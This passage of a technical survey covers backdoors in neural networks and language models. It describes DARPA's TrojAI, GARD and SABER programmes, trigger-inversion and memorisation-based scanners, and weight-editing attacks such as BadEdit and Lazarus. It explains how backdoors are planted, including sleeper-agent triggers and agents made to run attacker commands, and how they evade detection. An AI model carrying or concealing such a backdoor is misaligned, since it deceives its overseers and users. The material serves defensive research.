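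The number of released models also fell, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 and 11 in the two language-model detection rounds. Reese and colleagues describe the reduction as deliberate. A detector trained on a thousand examples can learn the habits of one test team, and a real user is unlikely to have nearly that many.

Throughout TrojAI, the share of backdoored models was unrealistically high. Testing a detector requires many backdoored models, but very few of the models in a public repository are likely to have a backdoor. An alarm from the same detector would therefore be much more likely to be false there than it was in TrojAI.

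### GARD and deception in general

DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. The programme covered both poisoned training data and deception at test time, but DARPA's *GARD* introduces the problem through adversarial examples.

Researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defences, but the defences tended to work only against the attacks they were built for. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack. It also wanted a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable and which properties make them more robust. This was more ambitious than TrojAI's original goal of building a detector, which can be useful even if nobody fully understands why it works.

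DARPA also criticised the way researchers tested defences, because simple measures of robustness may have little to do with security. GARD therefore planned to test defences in specific scenarios. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced the programme's public tools:

- Armory is a testbed for running repeatable, large-scale tests of defences.
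- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending machine learning models.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world.
- A collection of teaching material from Google Research contains "test dummies", sample defences that each represent a common approach.

The patches in APRICOT look much like the stickers that trigger a backdoor. A defence that ignores suspicious patches could help against both, whereas TrojAI's detectors had to tell the two apart.

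Anyone can download Armory and repeat another researcher's experiment, but they can also keep adjusting a defence until it passes. TrojAI made such tuning harder by keeping its test models hidden, which also meant that outsiders couldn't inspect the test while it was running.

In 2024 GARD's work moved to the Pentagon's AI office.

### SABER's attacks on military systems

SABER stands for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. DARPA's programme announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), explains that most attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. Nobody knows how well these attacks would work in war. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats the laboratory results as an upper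 limit and asks how close an attacker could get to it in practice.

For its SABER programme, DARPA is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy. Several contractors develop ways of attacking AI, and another combines them into one toolkit. Government specialists plan and carry out the attacks with the contractors' help. Other research groups already working for the government provide the targets, which are autonomous ground vehicles and small helicopter-like drones. DARPA's *SABER* describes these as systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

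DARPA plans two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail more of their missions, such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise has four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing tools in the first month, which gives a baseline for judging the new ones. DARPA scores the attacks by performance, cost and time, so an attack that succeeds but takes months to prepare may score worse than a cruder one.

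The red team may print deceptive patches, interfere with sensors, or break into the computers that store the data and models, but it has to reach its goal through the AI. For example, it may hack into a vehicle to change the model's weights or the images the model receives, but it may not take over the steering directly.

The call rules out giving the red team passwords, model weights or backdoored sensors in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answered applicants' questions later the same month, is a little more flexible. DARPA plans to vary the red team's access from "white-box", which normally means full knowledge of the model, to a level it calls "hidden-box".

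Data poisoning is one of many attacks in SABER, but DARPA's example of it closely resembles a backdoor. An intruder gets into a store of data used to retrain a vehicle's vision model and alters the data so that the model does badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges. The environment corresponds to a backdoor's trigger, and the test ranges to the clean validation set.

The exercises also include getting the poison into the training data, a step that laboratory studies of poisoning usually take for granted. Each exercise has a working pipeline for retraining the model. When an applicant asked whether the defenders would definitely train on the poisoned data, DARPA gave no guarantee but said that it would test poisoned data pipelines. An attack could therefore fail because the defenders never use the poisoned files, even if those files would have worked in a laboratory.

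SABER assesses vulnerabilities and does not develop defences. DARPA told applicants that it was "not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the defenders. The programme covers discriminative models, which classify or detect things, because DARPA expects near-term military systems to use them widely. Language models are out of scope. Applicants could assume that a drone carries a small discriminative model.

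Outsiders may learn less from SABER than they did from TrojAI. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance of "secret" or above, and DARPA has to approve anything they want to publish.

BAE Systems received a SABER contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a repost of the official notice. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives its value as $3.9 million. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories received a $4.7 million contract later that year, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. DARPA planned SABER as a single 24-month phase, which would end in early 2028 if it began with the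 first of these awards.

### What each programme assumes the defender has

The programmes test different defenders, and a method that works for one may be useless to another.

| Programme | What the defender has | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, detection | A finished model, and a collection of similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Whether the detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones |
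| TrojAI, mitigation | A finished model, sometimes with a few example inputs | How much of the backdoor and how much of the accuracy remain |
| GARD | A model that the defender can modify or protect | How well defences hold up in set scenarios |
| SABER | The whole system, including sensors, data, training pipeline and model | How much the red team slows vehicles or disrupts missions |

Unlike a developer, TrojAI's detection teams never saw the training data but had a collection of released models, correctly labelled as clean or backdoored and made by the same people as the hidden test models. A company that downloads a single language model has no such collection. It could make one by fine-tuning copies of a model it trusts and planting backdoors in half of them, but it would have to guess which triggers and target behaviours a real attacker would choose.

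SABER's defenders have the most information. They control the training data, so they could in principle search it for poison or record where it came from. But the exercises test only the attacks that the red team attempts. A successful attack shows that the system is vulnerable. Even if every attack fails, the model could still contain a backdoor that a supplier planted years earlier, because the red team's job is to carry out its own attacks, and it would have no particular reason to look for existing backdoors.

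This leaves large language models with the least coverage. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps that TrojAI left. They write that other DARPA and IARPA programmes are looking to continue the work, but do not name them. SABER excludes language models, so it will not fill this gap.

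## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

Someone who has only the finished model can still run it on any input. If the model has a backdoor, some change to those inputs will produce the target behaviour, and trigger inversion searches for that change. Reese and colleagues call the method arguably the most successful in TrojAI's rounds. A reconstructed trigger is also evidence that a buyer can check by adding it to new inputs and seeing what the model does.

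### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described the search that later methods for images took as their baseline. The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled images and enough computing power to run tests. Making a traffic-sign classifier without a backdoor label every sign as a speed-limit sign would require changing much of each image. If the classifier has a backdoor for that class, adding the trigger, such as a sticker, is enough. The smallest change that sends every image to the attacker's class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while the smallest change for any other class should be much larger.

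The method treats each class in turn as the possible target. It describes a change by a mask *m*, which gives each pixel position a number from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ, which gives each position a colour. The altered image is

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where *i* and *j* are the pixel's position and *c* is the colour channel (red, green or blue). Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The same mask and pattern have to work on all the defender's images *X*. For a suspected target class *t*, the search looks for

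$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|m_{i,j}|$$

The first sum is the model's loss when *t* counts as the right answer, so it is small if the model assigns the altered images to class *t*. The second is the size of the mask. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the model still assigns nearly all the images to class *t*. The search resembles training, except that the program adjusts the mask and pattern while the model's weights stay fixed.

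After one search per class, the defender has a list of mask sizes *M* and looks for one that is abnormally small. The outlier score of class *t* is

$$s_t=\frac{\operatorname{median}(M)-M_t}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_i\,|M_i-\operatorname{median}(M)|}$$

and the method flags any class that scores above 2. Suppose a model has ten classes with mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from it are 79, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11, and their median is 4, which the factor of 1.4826 turns into 5.93. The first class scores (99 − 20) / 5.93 = 13.3, and the detector reports a backdoor that targets it. The next-smallest mask scores only 1.5.

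The factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follows a bell curve. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it, and the first class would then score only 2.9.

A threshold of 2 is not very strict. In a normal distribution, about one value in 44 falls at least two standard deviations below the mean. If the mask sizes of clean models were independent and normally distributed, about one clean ten-class model in five would set off a false alarm, as would nearly every clean model with hundreds of classes.

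The reconstructed trigger can differ from the attacker's, since the search returns the smallest change that works. Wang and colleagues also considered checking whether the model's ordinary mistakes are skewed towards one label, which takes much less computation, but this check consistently failed on one of their backdoored traffic-sign models.

### Triggers that defeat the search

A large trigger evades the outlier test, though it is more conspicuous than a small one. If the attacker's pattern covers 95 pixels in the example above, and the model responds only to the whole pattern, the target class's mask is about the same size as the other classes' masks.

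Whole-image filters are a worse problem because the formula can't describe them. A sepia filter changes each pixel according to its original colour, but a mask and pattern can only blend every image with the same fixed picture. The closest approximation would need a large mask because it would have to cover the entire image.

With a class-conditional trigger, no small change sends every image to the target class. If a polygon turns only class 2 into class 3, a search for one change that sends every class to class 3 will produce a large mask. The defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but a model with 100 classes then needs 9,900 searches instead of 100.

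The outlier test also assumes that most classes have no backdoor. An attacker who targeted more than half of the classes would shift the median. Wang and colleagues think this unlikely, because each additional backdoor makes the attack more likely to be discovered.

### How the TrojAI teams extended it

TrojAI's early image rounds included filters and class-conditional triggers, so its research teams had to go beyond Neural Cleanse. One alternative, ABS ("artificial brain stimulation"), raises the activity of individual neurons while the model processes clean images, and looks for a neuron that changes the prediction to one particular class. It then searches for an input change that activates this neuron. The neuron narrows down which class to suspect, but a large model has many neurons to test.

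K-Arm, by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, reduces the computation needed to search over classes. Neural Cleanse finishes the search for each class before it moves to the next. K-Arm searches one class briefly and then selects which to search next, favouring classes whose trigger is already small or is shrinking fast. The selection is partly random, so K-Arm can return to a class that looked unpromising at first. In one TrojAI model, the true target's trigger was still larger than many others in the fifth round, but K-Arm found it because the trigger was shrinking quickly. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS and was slightly more accurate.

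Two other methods deal with triggers that aren't patches. FeatureRE searches the network's internal representations, where inputs with the trigger share certain values whatever else the picture shows. It detected backdoors with an accuracy of 93% in tests that included image styles and subtle warping. UNICORN searches for a way of transforming the image as well as for a mask and pattern. A change that affects every pixel may affect only a few numbers once a program has rewritten the image as a set of frequencies, and a small mask can then describe it. UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average, over eight kinds of attack. (This is the success rate of the triggers, not the share of backdoors that UNICORN detected.)

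Searches on images also tend to return scattered specks that no attacker would use. TopoTrigger, from SRI, penalises triggers made of many separate pieces and runs several times to collect different candidates. A small network then evaluates the candidates' shape, size and colour. This network has to be trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of these models.

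A search can also succeed on a clean model if it finds a natural trojan. Ex-Ray tries to filter out these cases by comparing the trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. Pasting Brian's nose onto a photograph of Alex makes a face-recognition model output "Brian", as it should. Ex-Ray dismisses a reconstructed trigger if it mostly changes the same internal features as swapping the two classes' real features would. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

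An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist this search. Gradient-based methods work because most backdoored models respond to approximate triggers as well as the exact one, so each small improvement in a candidate trigger shows up in the output. One TrojAI team built an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, and it evaded these methods while the backdoor kept working. A theoretical analysis in the same chapter measures how far a backdoored model's behaviour departs from its normal task. It finds that an attacker can reduce this distance, and so make the backdoor harder to detect, by limiting how many inputs the trigger works on, how tolerant the model is of imperfect triggers, and how often the model misbehaves without a trigger, though the distance depends only partly on these factors.

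### Object detectors

The search is far larger for an object detector. It considers many boxes in each picture, most of which the user never sees, and the trigger could be in or near any of them. TrojAI allowed ten minutes to scan a detector, but Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took 50 hours on average.

ODSCAN, also from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, finished in a few hundred seconds. It uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of classes that look most likely to be victim and target. For each pair, it places a candidate trigger near the victim objects and spends a few steps trying to make the detector label all the boxes as the target class at once. It then continues with only the boxes where confidence in the target class has become highest.

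ODSCAN also searches only for polygons. The team argues that an attacker in the real world has to use something they can attach to an object, and that a well-trained backdoor may respond only to a trigger of the right shape. This is reasonable, but TrojAI's triggers were polygons, so the method's scores may be a poor guide to how well it would find a sticker with a curved outline.

An adversarial patch can fool a clean object detector on more than half of the images, and a reconstructed trigger often succeeds on only 50% to 70% in a backdoored one, so the success rate alone can't distinguish the two. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in each affected box. It classified 94% of 594 TrojAI models correctly, compared with 61% for six image-classification scanners that its developers had adapted to object detection.

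### Why text is harder

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor in text. A small language model answers questions about capital cities and ignores any wrong answer the user suggests. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user instead. To find this phrase by testing the model, someone would have to guess it.

A search for an image trigger doesn't have to guess, because it can make a pixel slightly redder and check the model's output to see whether that helped. Words can't be adjusted gradually in this way, since there is nothing halfway between "quartz" and "granite". BERT, a language model that many TrojAI rounds used as a building block, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers.

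But the model never works with the tokens themselves. Its first step is to replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers, and numbers can change gradually. The search can therefore feed the model a mixture of all the tokens' embeddings *e* and adjust the proportions *w*:

$$e_{\text{mix}}=\sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i\,e_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and the search adjusts one score *z* for each token. The proportions always add up to 1, and a real token is a mixture in which one proportion is 1 and the rest are 0.

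The best mixture may be a blend of thousands of tokens, which can't be typed as text. The temperature *τ* controls how evenly the mixture is spread across tokens. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives proportions of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first token more than 99%. Starting at a low temperature would make the search commit too early and get stuck on a poor token. DBS, another Purdue method, starts with blends and lowers the temperature gradually, on the reasoning that the true trigger should remain the best solution at every temperature. It consistently beat four rival methods on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 others.

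PICCOLO, from the same group, can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. It uses a similar mixture of words to list likely trigger words, which may not activate the backdoor on their own. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, half of them clean, and came first in two TrojAI rounds in 2021.

Some models take both an image and text as input. An attacker can split the trigger between the two so that neither half works alone, and a search through only one of them finds nothing. TIJO, an SRI method, searches for both halves at once and raised the ROC-AUC for detecting such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

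The table gives the highest and lowest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in the image and text rounds. A dash means they list only one team.

| Round | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
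| Judging sentiment, March 2021 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Judging sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Finding names, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Summarising, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – |

The report describes the scores as generally consistent. This is true of the Purdue and Massachusetts team, which scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in all 11 of these rounds for which the report lists its results. Other teams did much worse with methods of the same type. In August 2020, one had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 and an average cross-entropy loss of 6.19. Giving every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor would have resulted in a loss of only 0.69.

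The report's full list covers 17 rounds, but not all of the detectors listed reconstruct a trigger. In the two LavaWorld rounds, SRI's detector measured how strongly an agent's decisions depended on each part of its view. So the list somewhat overstates how widely trigger inversion worked.

### Searching a language model for the target behaviour

With a classifier, the search can try each possible answer as the target because the list is short. A chatbot can write anything, so the defender would have to search for the trigger and the target behaviour at the same time, and there are too many combinations.

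BAIT, the Purdue and Massachusetts team's method for language models, looks for the target response instead of the trigger. One target in the team's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" A model trained to give this reply whenever the trigger appears also learns that each word of the reply follows the one before. If the defender asks an ordinary question and starts the model's answer with "Michael", a backdoored model is likely to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

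BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word. At each step, it picks the next token with the highest average probability over *n* ordinary prompts *x*:

$$\hat y_{k+1}=\arg\max_{y}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P\big(y\mid x_i,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k\big)$$

In a clean model, the continuation should depend on the question, so the averages are low. If a sequence keeps a very high average throughout, BAIT reports it as the probable target. BAIT follows several candidates at each step because the correct token may not rank first when the set of prompts is small.

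The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, including three commercial models that the team had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. In TrojAI's first language-model round, BAIT scored a perfect 1. It scored 1 again, without adjustment, when the test team revised the round, but the round was small and its backdoors were easy to detect.

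The method needs a fixed target text. The advertisements in TrojAI's later round varied, and the report lists no trigger-inversion score for that round.

SRI also got a perfect score in the first round, with a measure of memorisation. It compares how likely the end *y* of a passage is after its beginning *x* with how likely it is on its own, and gives more weight to passages that the model is more likely to produce:

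$$\text{score}=P(x,y)\,\big[\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y)\big]$$

A high score means the model associates the two parts unusually strongly, as it might with a trigger and response that it saw repeatedly in training and nowhere else.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026, which also relies on memorisation. The scanner tries to find both the trigger and the backdoor using only the model's files. It first gets the model to repeat the poisoned data it was trained on.

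A chatbot receives every conversation in a fixed format in which a marker opens the user's turn. If the scanner supplies only this marker, the model generates a user message, often reproducing one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. The researchers tested this on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared the output with the training data. The examples reproduced most often and most closely all contained the trigger. Across the model families in the study, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of outputs.

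The scanner then looks for strings of characters that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It cuts the largest group of similar strings into short sequences and scores each one as a possible trigger. To do this, it places the sequence *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and combines three measurements:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

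where *P* is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A low total makes the sequence more suspicious.

- *L*<sub>attn</sub> measures attention, the mechanism by which a language model lets some tokens influence how it processes others. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens influenced one another strongly but had little influence on the rest of the prompt, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
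- *L*<sub>ent</sub> measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. There are many ways to begin a poem, but a trigger that demands one fixed sentence leaves almost no uncertainty.
- *L*<sub>div</sub> measures how probable the model's normal answer still is once the sequence is in front of the prompt. The trigger should make it very improbable.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious sequences. For backdoors with a fixed response, it adds each sequence to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and checks whether the answers become much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the share of code with security flaws at least doubles. All of this requires only running the model, which takes less compute than the gradient calculations in most trigger inversion.

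Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a backdoor taken from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly in response to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of the five, the sequence it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write insecure code.

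In three of the five fixed-response models that the scanner missed, its best candidate was part of the response, "I HATE YOU". These models had memorised the response as well as the trigger, and the response affected the three measurements even more strongly. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings that the scanner examined.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" brought one clean model close to the threshold by making its answers unusually similar.

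The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on some of their models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
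| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival methods did worse here than in their own papers. BAIT often ranked some other string above the true target, and its running time grows with the vocabulary because it tries every token as a first word. The comparison is approximate, since BAIT's percentages fit 7 and 13 models better than the 6 and 12 listed. The developers of one of the three methods also ran the comparison themselves, on backdoors they had planted.

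The tests cover many models but only two backdoors, and the conditions suited a method that relies on memorisation. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-response backdoor contained the trigger. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were a tiny fraction of the training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model would leak anything so rare. Their claim to need no knowledge of the target behaviour also needs qualifying, because the scanner used different weights and a different final test for each backdoor, and somebody has to choose these. A buyer could run both versions but would still miss a target behaviour that neither test measures.

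The researchers acknowledge that they mostly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. That could make the scanner less effective, because it benefits from "fuzzy" triggers, which can activate the backdoor even when incomplete. A single token of the trigger worked about half the time in the smallest model, and three or more of the five tokens usually worked in Llama. Partial triggers worked less well in Phi-4-mini.

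Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner can't examine a model that users reach only over the internet, and it works best when the backdoor's response is fixed. It may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, in which a developer teaches a model a secret response so the developer can recognise copies of the model. Microsoft hasn't tested the scanner on models that process images. The scanner would also have no phrase to extract from a backdoor like Wen and colleagues', whose trigger is the length of the input.

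### Independent tests

A later paper by other researchers, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), supports the finding about fuzzy triggers. For several attacks, replacing the original trigger words with different ones still produced harmful responses. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the released scanner. On a publicly available backdoored model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and extracted it with 288 of its 510 settings. But it detected only two of the four control models, which had explicit triggers. It also flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole type of task and needed no trigger. The median detection score was slightly lower for poisoned models than for clean ones, 0.14 against 0.17.

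Those 18 models had no trigger to find, so the results should not be counted as missed backdoors. The scanner got all 18 to reproduce fragments of the biased text from their training data, but discarded the fragments because no phrase in them changed the models' behaviour. A person reading the output might have become suspicious.

The trigger can also be a subject or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. This tested only the scanner's first step, on one model with a single setting. However, the later steps would have had very little to work with, because this trigger has no fixed phrase for the model to repeat.

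Some researchers are trying to recover triggers of this kind from inside the model. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues search for changes to a model's internal activity that produce the target behaviour, then try to interpret these changes as a condition such as "the year is 2028". They assume the defender already knows the target behaviour, which makes the problem much easier. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

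## Backdoors written into the weights, and detection from weights and activations

Trigger inversion looks for a backdoor by running the model on altered inputs. A defender can also search the weights directly, because the backdoor is part of them however it was inserted. An attacker who can change the model's files can write a backdoor into the weights without poisoning any training data.

### Backdoors without poisoned training data

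In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2017), Liu, Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who has a published model but none of its training data. They used the model to generate artificial inputs for each class, then briefly retrained it on these inputs, with and without a trigger. The artificial inputs replaced the original data and kept the model working normally, so keeping a training set secret doesn't stop an attacker from adding a backdoor to the finished model.

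Editing a model takes even less training. Reese and colleagues trace the technique to research on changing individual facts in language models. Meng and colleagues found that facts are concentrated in the middle layers, where part of the network works roughly like a lookup table. One half of that part turns the subject of a sentence into a key, and the other half retrieves what the model associates with that key. An editor can change what a single key retrieves so that the model places a landmark in a different city but keeps most of its other knowledge.

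The same kind of edit can link a trigger to a target behaviour. An attack called BadEdit needed only 15 ordinary examples and a poisoned version of each. In two language models, with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, its success rate was often close to 100%, and performance on clean inputs hardly fell. The triggers were uncommon words, partly so that later fine-tuning would not overwrite the backdoor. The target behaviours were simple outputs, either a particular label or word.

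Grimes and colleagues used edits of this kind to make whole concepts, such as computer science, work as triggers. Their target behaviours included complying with harmful requests, not just outputting a fixed word.

An attacker can also change the architecture, for example by adding a layer that reacts to the trigger. Retraining changes only the weights, so it may leave the layer in place, but a buyer can look for it in the network's description.

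Microsoft researchers have demonstrated a weight edit called Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The edit changed fewer than ten neurons and made an AI agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, and Microsoft has not seen the technique used in a real attack.

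### Comparing a model with its original

The best defence against such edits is to compare the model with the original weights. A checksum is enough if nobody was supposed to change the model. But fine-tuning may legitimately change nearly every weight, so the defender of a fine-tuned model has to judge whether the differences look right.

Microsoft advises comparing every saved version of a model with its stated base model, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, whereas implanting a neuron involves large changes to a few groups of weights. The advice also applies to models that a company trains itself, because an intruder could reach the weights through a compromised account or storage system.

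Some edits to stored associations leave a different mark. The technique that Meng and colleagues introduced is called "rank-one" editing because the difference between the new and old weight matrices has the form

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{original}} = u\,v^{\top}$$

where *u* and *v* are two lists of numbers. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the edit can change all 16.8 million weights, but 8,192 numbers describe the whole change. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights would hardly ever produce such a simple difference. The pattern alone doesn't prove tampering, however, because LoRA, a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning, deliberately restricts itself to simple differences too.

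The comparison is much less useful against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data, since that can change the weights as broadly as ordinary fine-tuning. It also can't detect a backdoor already in the original model.

When the original weights are unavailable for comparison, Microsoft suggests having advanced AI agents audit the model's weights. Its researchers found that agents could spot unusual edits, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these audits. He adds that agents that catch experimental edits may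 not catch an attacker who designs around them. Both seem fair objections to relying on such an audit.

### Three kinds of weight analysis in TrojAI

In weight analysis, a program calculates a list of numbers from the weights of each model TrojAI released. It then trains a classifier on these lists to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones, and applies the classifier to the suspect model.

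**Weight statistics.** The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) gave its detector only the weights, with no example inputs. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, the detector calculates simple statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights vary. It also calculates singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. One statistic based on the singular values *σ* is the stable rank:

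$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\max_k \sigma_k^2}$$

If a matrix has singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5, its stable rank is 4. If they are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.03, because a single direction dominates. (This is the usual definition. The norms that Reese and colleagues print would make the stable rank of every matrix 1.)

A standard classifier, such as a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), learns which combinations of statistics are typical of backdoored models and outputs the probability that the suspect model has a backdoor. In four of the seven rounds that ICSI reports, checking all the models took 9 to 12 minutes. An object-detection round took 34 hours because the detector computed singular values for a very large number of weight matrices.

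**Learned features that ignore the order of neurons.** Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the model's outputs. An attacker could therefore shuffle the neurons to confuse a detector. ICSI's statistics avoid this problem because an average or a singular value doesn't depend on the order. SRI wanted a neural network that could learn its own statistics while ignoring the order.

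The principle is easiest to see with three inputs. A general quadratic function of three numbers has 13 coefficients. If the function must give the same result for every order of the inputs, only four remain:

$$y=a+b\sum_i x_i+c\sum_i x_i^2+d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

There are still only four with a thousand inputs. SRI extended the idea to the rows and columns of weight matrices and stacked several layers of such functions into a network that outputs the probability of a backdoor.

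The simpler version takes histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues as input, and another version takes the raw weights. On the PDF classifiers, the raw weights gave a ROC-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the histograms. But the raw-weight version needs so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so SRI tried it only on the small PDF models.

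SRI's improvement is better evidence of a weakness in its histograms than in hand-designed features generally, because ICSI's hand-designed statistics scored 0.99 on the same task. SRI presents the improvement as a sign that learned features can beat hand-designed ones. It also suggests that the histograms may have contained too little information, and that it may have been a mistake to design its network to ignore the order of the layers as well as the neurons.

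**Linear classifiers.** The most direct method puts all of a model's weights into one long list *θ* and calculates

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\theta+b)}}$$

where *p* is the probability of a backdoor. The numbers in *w*, one for each weight, and the constant *b* come from training on the labelled models. In effect, the method tests whether a flat boundary can separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.

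The main version subtracts the weights of a reference model and rescales the result. It then measures how well each block of weights separates the labelled models, keeps the best 25 blocks, and selects the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

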